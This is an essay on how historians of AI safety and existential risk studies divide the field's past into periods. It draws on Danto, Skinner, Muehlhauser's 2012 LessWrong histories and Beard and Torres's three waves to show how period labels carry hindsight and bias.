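# How the history of AI safety is divided into periods, and what each division implies

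## What dividing history into periods does, and the events that AI safety's historians divide

AI safety is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The term can cover any such harm, including biased software, but most people who have written the field's history use it to mean preventing catastrophe, especially human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which are known as existential risks. People who work in the field have written most of these histories, beginning in 2012. They divide the past into periods but disagree about where to divide it.

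In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), the second era "culminates" in the book and the third begins shortly afterwards. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology on Timelines Wiki, lists it as one event among many in a period that runs from 2013 to 2022. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a history written from inside the Singularity Institute, predates the book and so could not use it to mark a period. All three have their dates right, but they differ because they divide the past by different criteria and were written in different years.

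Historians call the division of history into periods "periodization". *Periodization*, an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), treats it as a form of classification in which a period groups a stretch of time under a unifying concept and emphasizes how it differs from the times before and after. One benefit is that period names save words. The historian Penelope Corfield (2025) points out in *Identifying Different Eras of Time* that "in medieval England" is much shorter than a phrase that spells out ten centuries by date. But the names also imply opinions about history. Daniel Woolf observes in *Periodization: a Defence* that the Middle Ages are "middle" only to someone who already has a view of what came before and after them.

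Five questions bring out the opinions in any such scheme:

1. What is the criterion? Something has to change for a new period to begin, such as the field's method, its values, its organizations or the attention the public pays it.
2. What are the boundary events, the ones the writer uses to end one period and start the next?
3. What becomes prehistory? Every scheme starts the field somewhere and treats earlier work as anticipation.
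4. What does the last era look like? The writer lives in it and does not know how it ends.
5. Who wrote the scheme, and when?

Periods tend to get shorter as they approach the present, which the literary critic Eric Hayot, whom Woolf cites, attributes to "chronological narcissism". Timelines Wiki, for example, has a period of fifty years (1950 to 2000), then one of about a dozen, then one of ten. Some of that shortening must reflect a real increase in activity, since far more people worked on AI safety in 2020 than in 1970, but a reader can't tell how much from the scheme alone. Histories of recent events also include living people, and readers of *AI Risk and Opportunity* found it odd to meet their colleagues as historical figures. One laughed out loud at the section named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute then in his early thirties, and thought it premature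 to raise him to "the pantheon of history". Another thought the tone was like that of a high school textbook.

### Narrative sentences and the first AI safety organization

In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto explained why historians need hindsight. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on his argument, retells its central thought experiment, in which an Ideal Chronicler knows every event the moment it happens and writes all of it down. When Protestant nobles throw the emperor's officials out of a castle window in Prague in 1618, the Chronicler records it but cannot write "The Thirty Years War begins", because nobody could yet know that a war would follow and last thirty years. Likewise, on the day Isaac Newton is born, the Chronicler can record only the birth of a baby.

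Danto uses the term "narrative sentence" for a description of an event that refers to something later. Almost everything historians write is of this kind. The Chronicler's record would therefore make poor history, even though it is complete, because it has no such sentences. The name of almost any period is in effect a short narrative sentence.

*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why a description may have to wait. The later events it refers to may not have happened yet, as with the length of the war, or the events may all have happened but the concept needed to describe them is missing. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and walked past the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left there. Darwin learned to recognize them as evidence of a glacier only years later.

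Both reasons apply to the seemingly simple statement that the Singularity Institute was the first AI safety organization. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, and a Chronicler could have recorded that much the same day. But it could be first in more than a trivial sense only once there was a second, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford didn't open until 2005. People also formed the category "AI safety organization" later, when there were enough such bodies to need a name.

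So far the hindsight is harmless, and the sentence fairly describes what the institute became, but it misleads about what the three founders set out to do in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that acts for humanity's benefit, so the founders were concerned with safety from the start, but they planned to build the AI. Burden and colleagues describe a later turn away from creating or hastening advanced AI and towards the safety problems it would pose. They find it unclear exactly when that turn came, though according to Timelines Wiki the official mission changed in 2007.

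In general, it seems fair for a period name to use later knowledge to say how an event turned out to matter. When the name is treated as an account of what people meant or knew at the time, it becomes presentism, the habit of describing or judging the past by the concerns of the writer's own time.

Danto himself concluded, more pessimistically, that organizing events into stories brought in "an element of sheer arbitrariness", and many philosophers since have taken him to show that historical knowledge differs in kind from scientific knowledge. *What did Danto show?* disputes this with an example from biology. When a population splits in two, biologists have to wait many generations to learn whether a new species had begun to form, yet nobody concludes that biology is arbitrary. The most recent breaks in AI safety's history are in a similar position. Anyone who announced in early 2023 that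 the chatbot ChatGPT had opened a new era might prove correct, but nobody could have known it at the time.

### How a field acquires its ancestors

Presentism most affects accounts of prehistory. Woolf warns that once people treat a period as having a fixed essence, they slip easily into finding "forerunners" and "anticipations" of it. In a companion timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) writes that the mathematician John von Neumann "came very close to articulating" the intelligence explosion in 1949. This is the idea, set out by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, that a machine able to design better machines could set off a runaway process. Von Neumann was writing about automata that build other automata, and only someone who had read Good could see that work as coming close to Good's idea.

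The similarity is real, and a historian may well want to point it out, but it matters who identified it. Timelines Wiki lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the consequences of automation, and adds that in 2013 a commentator, Jonah Sinick, noticed how much it resembled Yudkowsky's thinking. The wiki's entries for books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, by Blay Whitby and by the legal scholar Richard Posner all refer to one 2013 blog post about earlier work, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was later named. To a fair extent, then, MIRI itself chose which earlier works are listed as precursors of its own.

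Other histories choose different predecessors. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* puts Nancy Leveson's 1995 work beside Good's. Leveson, a safety engineer, argued that safety belongs to a whole system and cannot come from making one component safe. Timelines Wiki has no rows between 1993 and 1996 and does not include her. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for defining the field as all efforts to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. Under this definition, bias, misinformation and privacy, which have long been marginal topics, are continuous with the central ones. A historian who accepts it has much more history to cover and much less reason to begin with the Singularity Institute.

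Where a history starts also affects what seems to have caused the events in it. In an example Woolf takes from the historian Janet Abu-Lughod, the rise of Europe looks like the result of European qualities if the account starts in the sixteenth century. If it starts in the thirteenth, Europe's rise looks more like luck, made possible by the decline of stronger Asian trading systems. Similarly, a history of AI safety that starts in 2000 presents the field as the creation of a small group of enthusiasts, while one that starts with Wiener presents it as an old worry among engineers that the group revived.

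### What historians ask of a period

Historians have no settled rules for dividing history into periods. Woolf notes that there is plenty of writing on whether particular schemes are legitimate, but relatively little on what entitles anyone to declare a period. Still, good practice is not hard to find.

A periodization must first state its criterion. In *Cross-Cultural Interactions and Periodization in World History*, Jerry Bentley (1996) divided world history into six periods based on contact between societies through mass migration, imperial expansion and long-distance trade. He conceded that these periods could not cover all of the world for all of time. Because he named his criterion, other historians could argue with it. In *The Problem of Interactions in World History*, Patrick Manning (1996) accepted the criterion but also asked for an explicit contrast between periodizations built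 on different criteria, to show the strengths and weaknesses of each.

The criterion should also be applied consistently. If a change of method opens an era, a change of method should also close it, and an event that changed no methods should not be a boundary, however famous it is. CLT's *Texts in Context* says that schemes go wrong less often because of malice than because their own principles are applied inconsistently. It is an exam company's blog and not a strong authority, but the point doesn't depend on it.

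Periods also have to fit the evidence. The French medievalist Jacques Le Goff, famous for remarking that there is nothing neutral or innocent about cutting up time, still insists in *Periodization and Globalization*, the conclusion to his last book, that a period must correspond to the lives people actually lived, as far as the sources allow anyone to reconstruct them. Helen Fulton (2015), in her review of *Must We Divide History Into Periods?*, describes how he tested the Renaissance this way. He looked at religion, technology, art, government and more, found no decisive break before the middle of the eighteenth century, and concluded that the Renaissance was the last part of a long Middle Ages. Fulton objects that he never asked who gains from the label "Renaissance", given its academic prestige. The same question applies when a participant in AI safety dates a new era from the founding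 of his own institute.

The historian Marc Bloch, whom ISKO quotes, warned against the "false precision" of political events, because changes in the economy or in what people believe do not have exact dates as a king's accession does. Events still make attractive boundaries between periods because they are simple and easy to remember. In AI safety, the events with exact dates include publications and product launches, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. But researchers who had worked on the mathematics of idealized agents took up experiments on neural networks over a number of years, so no single day marks that change.

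### The events

Most of the dates below come from Timelines Wiki. The entries stay close to what someone could have written at the time, but choosing these sixteen from thousands required hindsight.

- **1863:** Samuel Butler publishes "Darwin among the Machines", which raises the possibility that machines will supplant humans as the dominant form of life.
- **1950:** Alan Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".
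- **1960:** Norbert Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation".
- **1965:** I. J. Good writes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".
- **1993:** Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- **1995:** Nancy Leveson publishes her work on system safety.
- **2000:** Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute.
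- **2005:** Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2008:** Steve Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that advanced AI systems will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a many-layered neural network, wins a leading image-recognition contest.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI.
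- **2016:** Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".
- **2020:** OpenAI unveils the language model GPT-3.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.

Sources can disagree even about when an event happened. Burden and colleagues write that the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2012, while Timelines Wiki lists the name change under the period that begins in 2013.

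### The common four-part division

People in the field often divide these events into four eras: a singularitarian one, one after *Superintelligence*, a deep learning one and one after ChatGPT. A singularitarian is someone who expects superhuman machine intelligence to transform the world and wants to help bring it about. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks like AlexNet. Written histories vary in the periods they use. Those in the web page *History of AI Safety* include philosophical speculation from the 1950s to 2000, the formation of a "rationalist community" up to 2012, and the field's growing academic legitimacy between 2012 and 2020.

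The four-part version works well enough as shorthand, but it is obviously flawed as a periodization. Its labels name an ideology, a book, a technique and a product, and things so different in kind do not end one another. People could remain singularitarians after Bostrom published his book, and ChatGPT can hardly have ended the deep learning era, since it is itself a product of deep learning.

The order of the eras is also questionable. *Diary of a Doomer*, a participant's memoir, dates the deep learning revolution to AlexNet's success in 2012, but the book that marks an earlier era came out two years later. The usual order makes sense only if the third era begins when safety researchers took up deep learning, some years after other AI researchers did.

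Using a single criterion would clear up much of this, but it would exclude events that matter by other criteria. If the criterion is public attention, the book and the launch of ChatGPT both count as boundaries, but AlexNet doesn't, because few people outside computer science noticed it. If the criterion is research method, the slow move to working on neural networks becomes the main event. ChatGPT's launch then has a much weaker claim to be a boundary, since safety researchers were experimenting on language models before it came out.

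## The 2012 histories written inside the Singularity Institute

In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, published two posts on the history of concern about AI on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. Both were part of the series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The first, "Humanity's Efforts So Far", is a narrative running from 1863 to the month of writing. The second, "A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments", lists ideas by year and stops at 1993.

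The posts predate AlexNet, ChatGPT and *Superintelligence*, but Muehlhauser knew that Bostrom's book was coming. He expected it to sum up a decade of work, much of it unpublished, by the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so in 2012 the book looked more like the end of a period than the start of one. He left a placeholder comment under the timeline to link to whenever he cited "Bostrom, forthcoming". A reader asked when the book would be on sale, and the reply gave a 75% chance of a date between October 2013 and April 2014. It came out in July 2014.

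### An early history, a modern era and three living men

The first post's "Early history" section opens with Samuel Butler and closes with a 1984 warning from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that machines might misread what their makers want. "The Modern Era" then begins with Vernor Vinge. Muehlhauser doesn't state a criterion for the division, but the change is fairly clear, in that the early thinkers mostly appear one at a time, each with a quotation, while from the 1990s people argue with one another, above all on the extropians mailing list. The list, launched in 1991, was for people who hoped that technology would let humans outgrow their biological limits.

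That is a sensible place to put a break, though it partly reflects which conversations left a record. Muehlhauser mentions that people had discussed AI risk before then at MIT's AI laboratory, but nobody has a record because the web was not yet popular. A historian with transcripts from MIT might well start the modern era earlier.

Muehlhauser's account of the modern era also focuses on a few people. He gives one paragraph to academic work on machine ethics, which asks how to make less powerful machines behave well. He notes a "communication gap" between that literature and the literature on AI risk, and says that the existential question was left to the futurists from the online discussions. He then gives a section each to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Bostrom, and apologizes for writing more about Yudkowsky because the two work together.

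The Yudkowsky section includes smaller turning points. In February 2006 the investor Peter Thiel gave the institute $100,000, and with that, Muehlhauser writes, "the Singularity Institute as we know it today was born". In 2011 Muehlhauser took over, and a "major overhaul" followed. The institute published its first strategic plan and started its first donor database, and by March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011. All of this may be accurate, but few outsiders would date a new period from internal changes such as a donor database.

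A later section, "AI Risk Goes Mainstream", covers 1997 to 2010, when the philosopher David Chalmers published a paper on the subject. It overlaps with the modern era instead of following it, because the criterion has changed from conversation to public and academic attention.

### Good's association

In a 1970 paper, I. J. Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications of an "ultraintelligent machine", and the safeguards, by 1980. He wrote that this was his main reason for raising the matter, and that "an association for considering it should be started". Muehlhauser comments in the post that, unfortunately, nobody created such an association until either 1991, with the Extropy Institute, or 2000, with the Singularity Institute.

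Muehlhauser's "until" presents two or three decades as a wait for his own employer. Good wanted a body to discuss the machine, and neither institute closely matched that. The Extropy Institute promoted a broad optimism about technology, including AI, and the Singularity Institute at first planned to build the machine. Muehlhauser's "either" suggests that he wasn't sure which of them qualified.

The post also offers no evidence that the founders were acting on Good's proposal, and its own account suggests that they weren't. Yudkowsky became a singularitarian, by his own report, on reading a page of Vinge. When he set out his ideas at length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he cited hardly any earlier work, and Muehlhauser lists more than thirty pieces he could have cited, including Good's 1970 paper. In 2006 Yudkowsky still wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major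 works to cite". So Good proposed an association, and decades later other people founded something partly like it for their own reasons.

### The timeline and its labels

Unlike the first post, the timeline has a stated rule for inclusion. Muehlhauser includes only significant and novel ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, and leaves out works about whether AI is possible and forecasts of when it will arrive. The rule excludes Turing's famous 1950 paper, which the first post quotes, but admits a less famous 1951 piece in which Turing expects machines to take control.

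Each entry begins with a label for the idea Muehlhauser finds in the work. The table shortens these labels and gives the origin of any term coined after the work it describes.

| Year | Work | Idea in Muehlhauser's label | Later term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | Machines as an existential risk; relinquishing them | Existential risk (Bostrom, 2002) |
| 1921 | Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play) | Robots as an existential risk | Existential risk |
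| 1947 | Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (story) | Human values are fragile and complex; perverse instantiation | Perverse instantiation (Bostrom, unpublished in 2012) |
| 1948–49 | John von Neumann, lectures on automata | Precursor of the intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion (Good, 1965) |
| 1951 | Alan Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" | Machines could take over quickly | None |
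| 1959 | I. J. Good, on perceptrons | Intelligence explosion; need for human-friendly goals | Intelligence explosion |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (novel); a book by Cade | An arms race speeds takeover; one power ends up on top | Singleton (Bostrom) |
| 1970 | I. J. Good, on the future of computers | An association; switching off won't work; "pointless" optimization | None |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz, "The Ignorance Explosion" | Nobody can predict much beyond superintelligence | None |
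| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (novel) | Stealthy takeover; convergent instrumental goals; treacherous turn | Treacherous turn (Bostrom, unpublished in 2012) |
| 1982 | I. J. Good, on ethical machines | Build superintelligence first, then ask it about ethics | None |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* | Rush towards AI to survive other threats | None |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | Physical confinement will probably fail | None |

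Five of the thirteen entries refer ahead to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Two of these take their key term from a book that was not yet for sale, so a reader looking for the definition of "perverse instantiation" in 2012 would have found only the placeholder comment.

The rule excludes organizations, because founding one is not an idea. It also reduces Isaac Asimov to a cross-reference under Williamson, although his Three Laws of Robotics are, according to the first post, what most people associate with AI safety. Norbert Wiener's 1960 article does not appear. Muehlhauser may not have known of it, but the rule could also justify the omission, since the history already includes a 1947 short story about machines that follow their instructions with bad results.

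Muehlhauser stops at 1993 because interest grew after that and new ideas came much faster. Both posts put their main break at Vinge, one because a conversation starts there and the other because the list would have become too long.

### When a later label does harm

Historians of ideas have long labelled old works with new concepts. The best-known attack on this habit is Quentin Skinner's 1969 essay *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*. Skinner criticised scholars who read classic texts for a "dateless wisdom", and argued that they fell into several "mythologies". One was the mythology of prolepsis, which means treating something later as if it were already there. It confuses the significance an action has for later observers with the meaning it had for the person who did it.

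Skinner's example is an event used to mark the start of a period. Historians have said that the poet Petrarch opened the Renaissance when he climbed Mont Ventoux in 1336. This may be fair as one of Danto's narrative sentences, but it can't describe anything Petrarch was trying to do.

A related mistake is to find a whole doctrine in a passing remark. Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, made some comments about rulers and legislators that he took from Aristotle. Modern scholars debated whether he had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, whose origins lie some two centuries after his death. Skinner's test for such cases is that nobody can have meant something they could never have been brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant.

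Some of Muehlhauser's labels pass this test better than others. "Singleton" passes easily. Bostrom uses the word for a world in which one agency holds supreme power, and Cade had written in 1966 of "a single supreme central authority". "Perverse instantiation" also passes, though it sounds much less like the work it is applied to. Bostrom's term covers an AI that achieves its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. Williamson's robots must serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Minsky didn't have the later term in 1984, but he cited the same story as a case of a benevolent purpose gone wrong, in the afterword that Muehlhauser quotes in his first post.

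The labels given to Ryan's novel fit less well. His program learns to break into computers, improves itself, seeks to survive and acquire resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. In a treacherous turn, as Bostrom later defined it, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Hiding isn't quite the same as cooperating, but it is close enough for the label to be useful. "Convergent instrumental goals" is harder to justify because it refers to a general thesis, that agents with almost any final goal will want to survive and gain resources. Ryan's portrayal of one such program can't show that he held any view about other agents.

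One of Muehlhauser's labels obscures Good's point. In 1970 Good imagined machines that replace humanity and carry on a complex society without consciousness, so that it would all be "apparently pointless". Muehlhauser labels this the possibility of "pointless" optimization, with cross-references to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the label reads as a warning. But Good went on to say that many human societies, in which most people are miserable so that a few can live in luxury, have had negative utility. He called the machine society "preferable" to these because its utility would be zero. Muehlhauser does quote the whole passage, so readers can see this comparison.

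Skinner suggests that some classic texts may contain jokes that contemporaries would have caught at once. Butler may have been at least half joking when he demanded "war to the death" against every machine, but the phrase "Relinquishment of machine technology recommended" makes his demand sound like a serious policy proposal.

A comment under the first post contains a purer example. It quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree, who advised programmers in 1949 to take a "machine's-eye view", because a machine follows its instructions literally and cannot handle a case the instructions leave out. His example was a calculation with no instructions for negative values. The commenter suggests the passage as an opening for Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on the complexity of human values. It would make a good epigraph, but treating Hartree as an ancestor because of it would repeat the mistake about Marsilius.

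Skinner himself went further and thought that remarks about one thinker "anticipating" another were meaningless, since Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley. That seems too strong, because someone can reasonably ask who first had an idea without supposing that the person knew what would become of it. The labels are harmless when a reader in 2012 uses them to find early versions of familiar ideas, but misleading when the reader takes them as summaries of what Butler, Good or Ryan had to say.

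### The readers' objections

Some readers of the first post laughed at seeing their colleagues treated as historical figures, but others worried about how it would look to outsiders. One pointed out that people already accused the community of worshipping Yudkowsky, and suggested titling his section after his contributions rather than his name. Another asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people so often dismissed AI risk as "straight out of science fiction". Vinge was a professor, but the request shows that readers wanted predecessors who would help the cause in 2012.

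One reader doubted that the timeline had been worth writing, since knowing who first had an idea does little to settle what to do next. Muehlhauser answered that his assistants had done most of the work, and that an accurate picture of how many people were involved could "reduce unwarranted hero worship". One reader of the first post estimated that its plain summary had cut their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 percent. The timeline suits this aim better than the narrative, which devotes much of its length to three men. Muehlhauser introduces the timeline by saying that the ideas did not spring from "a Few Great Men" but changed gradually as they passed from mind to mind.

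Muehlhauser also hoped the history would help people estimate how often thinkers reach the same conclusions about AI independently. That estimate depends heavily on accurate labels. If Ryan's plot counts as a discovery of convergent instrumental goals, the thesis will seem to have occurred to people earlier and more often than it did, and so will seem more obvious. The entries also contain little information about who had read whom, so a reader can't easily tell independent discovery from borrowing.

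He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not met elsewhere, but he reported finding none. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the old writers had nothing more to offer, because someone who searches old books for early versions of current concepts will mostly find those concepts.

The sharpest objection was that the timeline was a "cherry picked set" that left out the many qualified people who were sceptical of "foom", slang for a very rapid intelligence explosion, or of the danger in general. Muehlhauser asked who had criticized these ideas before 1993. The critic replied that nobody bothers to rebut a claim before it becomes popular, and that people just voice other opinions instead. Muehlhauser repeated that his timeline ended in 1993 and invited examples. Another commenter asked the critic to take the question literally.

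Muehlhauser's question was fair, since he could not list rebuttals that nobody had written. But the timeline's inclusion rule had already excluded much of the disagreement, so readers see a century of people raising the alarm and nobody objecting. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, argued in 1972 that computers could not do much of what human intelligence does. If he was right, there would be no intelligence explosion, but his book falls outside the timeline because it is about whether AI is possible.

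The first post presents researchers who weren't worried about AI only as having fallen short. Muehlhauser finds it "rather alarming" that early AI scientists who expected success within decades took so little interest in safety. Skinner would object that people can't fail at something they never tried to do. Muehlhauser has a partial answer, because Turing and Good did worry in those same years, so their colleagues could have too.

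### From the posts to the wiki

The LessWrong wiki's article on the history of AI risk thought, which credits Muehlhauser's series as its basis, brought his scheme to readers who might never read the posts. It keeps his order of events, with Butler first, then the science fiction writers, then Turing and Good, and his division between an early era and a modern one that began with Vinge. It also keeps his habit of labelling earlier ideas with later terms. According to the article, Minsky's 1984 worry closely resembles the problem of "CEV", or coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

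The wiki article dropped many of Muehlhauser's qualifications. He had written that von Neumann came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the article suggests that Good "based his work" on von Neumann's speculations. It also treats Good's 1970 paper as the first explicit recognition of the risk, although Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 remark by Good about the possible "extermination of the human race".

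The article omits the Extropy Institute, which removes the doubt about whether the answer to Good came in 1991 or 2000. It describes the Singularity Institute as "the natural result" of Yudkowsky's research. Of the three men to whom Muehlhauser gave sections, the article names only Yudkowsky. It pairs him with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and does not mention Bostrom.

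## Three waves of existential risk studies, divided by values

Muehlhauser's two posts follow the idea of dangerous AI from thinker to thinker. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) covers the wider field of existential risk studies, which also includes nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. It divides the field mainly by what its members value. SJ Beard works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Emile Torres is a philosopher and a well-known critic of the field's dominant ethics. They wrote the first version in 2020, and the 2024 reprint still covers events only up to 2020.

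The three waves differ in their definitions of key terms, motivating values, ways of classifying risks, and methods. Before them came a prehistory of novelists and worried scientists. The waves were originally numbered, but this section names them to make them easier to follow. The transhumanist wave began in 2002 and is named for the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The longtermist wave, which puts great moral weight on the far future, grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good. Members of the systems wave, the most recent, study how disasters can spread through interdependent food supplies, governments, ecosystems and technologies.

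| Wave | Existential risk means | Values | Classification | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | The end of intelligent life from Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential | Transhumanism; as much well-being in the universe as possible | By outcome: bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers | Tracing each disaster from its cause; arguments from humanity's place in time |
| Longtermist | The loss of a large fraction of expected value | Doing the most good, mainly for future people | By how neglected, tractable and important a problem is | Expected value, subjective probabilities, expert surveys |
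| Systems | Nothing agreed; often just extinction or the collapse of civilization | Several, with more concern for people now alive | By critical systems, vulnerabilities and exposure | Systems theory; combining many disciplines |

The four grounds are less independent than the table suggests. Values largely determine the definition and the classification, though researchers can change their values and keep their methods. In Bostrom's classification, a bang is sudden extinction, and in a crunch people survive but never become "posthuman", meaning far more capable and longer-lived than humans are now. A shriek is a posthuman world that realizes only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and in a whimper a posthuman civilization slowly loses the things that people value. One of his crunches is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult. Someone who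 doesn't want humanity to become posthuman would hardly call this a disaster.

### Why the field begins in 2002

Before the nineteenth century, few people could have thought of human extinction as a natural event. Beard and Torres note that naturalists mostly denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that some old bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons. The prehistory therefore runs from works like Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons and pesticides.

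Beard and Torres date the start of the field to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) for two reasons. Bostrom treated all the dangers as a single category, whereas earlier writers had tended to take them one at a time. He also widened the concern from extinction and the collapse of civilization to anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential. The abstract of their 2020 version ties the field's emergence to the "formal conceptualization of existential risk", so the event that marks its beginning is a definition.

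This dating puts the philosopher John Leslie, who published *The End of the World* in 1996, before the field's beginning, although Beard and Torres name him as one of the two most notable contributors to its foundation. He is excluded only because he lacked Bostrom's concept of lost potential. The first reason hardly excludes him, since he discussed many dangers together. He also used the transhumanist wave's methods. Beard and Torres credit him with the most detailed defence of the doomsday argument, which treats each person as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. On this reasoning, if trillions were still to come, it would be surprising to find oneself among the first hundred billion, so extinction is probably closer than it seems. Bostrom called Leslie's book "excellent" and thanked him for comments.

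The other is the astronomer Martin Rees, whose position is odder. He published *Our Final Century* in 2003, a year after the field supposedly began, but Beard and Torres put the book in the prehistory because he wrote it as a scientist warning the public. They evidently use "prehistory" for a kind of writing as well as a period. In 2018 Rees and five others published a paper that Beard and Torres treat as a leading example of the systems wave. He then co-edited *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field.

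In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, with soot from fires filling the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. Beard and Torres use this chain of causes to illustrate how concerned scientists worked. They say Bostrom's generation "largely fell back on" the same approach, so the method changed little in 2002.

Sagan even shared some of the values. He calculated that extinction could prevent the lives of some 500 trillion future people, and he wanted to count them in the loss. Beard and Torres reply in a note that Sagan considered only extinction, while Bostrom also included disasters that people would survive. That difference is real, but it is a small basis for separating a field from its prehistory.

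Bostrom's own paper contains a similar exclusion. He complains that there is more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks, but a few pages later he mentions a "vast literature" on preventing nuclear war, to which he has nothing to add. Both statements can be true only if most of the work on nuclear war doesn't count as work on existential risk, even though Bostrom lists nuclear war as an existential risk.

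### The Singularity Institute's date

Beard and Torres write that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2005, while Timelines Wiki gives July 2000. The 2005 date can't be right, because a note in Beard and Torres's chapter cites a work that the institute published in 2001. Bostrom's paper also refers to a text by Yudkowsky on the institute's website, and its acknowledgements include Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the institute.

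The mistaken 2005 date makes the institute look like a product of the field that Bostrom's paper founded, but Bostrom was drawing on work the institute had already done. Beard and Torres do acknowledge this influence, saying that Bostrom was "echoing ideas" from Yudkowsky in 2002.

The scheme still holds after the correction, because it divides the waves by values, not by the founding of organizations, and the institute's founders held much the same values as the rest of the transhumanist wave. But the years just before 2002 then don't fit well anywhere in it, because the founders were not among the novelists and concerned scientists who make up its prehistory.

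The easiest fix is to start the transhumanist wave in the 1990s, which would make the scheme's starting date less exact but change little else. Beard and Torres say that a community of transhumanists formed online in the late 1980s and 1990s, and this community was the first audience for Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom presented it in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. That May, he announced a "presentable version" on the extropians mailing list, before giving the paper again at a conference in Berlin. On this view, 2002 is the year in which an existing community published its central definition.

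### Where AI appears

AI appears in every part of the scheme, but it is never the reason a new wave begins. In the prehistory, Beard and Torres credit Samuel Butler with the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. They credit Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" with the first case of machines causing human extinction through "value misalignment". This label fits badly, like some of Muehlhauser's, because Williamson's overprotective robots do not want anyone to die.

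For the transhumanist wave, AI was both a danger and a hope. Bostrom's paper ranks possible bangs roughly by probability and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation that humanity might be living in. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device. But he also thought that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because it could help with the other risks.

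AI safety became a priority in the longtermist wave. Beard and Torres say that many effective altruists chose to work on the "control problem", which they describe as the problem of building a superintelligence whose values match human ones. The altruists judged that the problem was tractable and that few others were working on it, so their money and effort would go further there than on nuclear weapons or climate change. They did not necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. AI safety then attracted large grants. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted $196 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder, for work on potential AI risks, against $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics.

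In the systems wave, AI loses its special position. Beard and Torres describe new interest in "medium-term" risks that arise from interactions between increasingly powerful AI and society, such as malicious use. They also draw on the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, who complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks, such as AI, that are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline. She says it neglects "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and overfishing.

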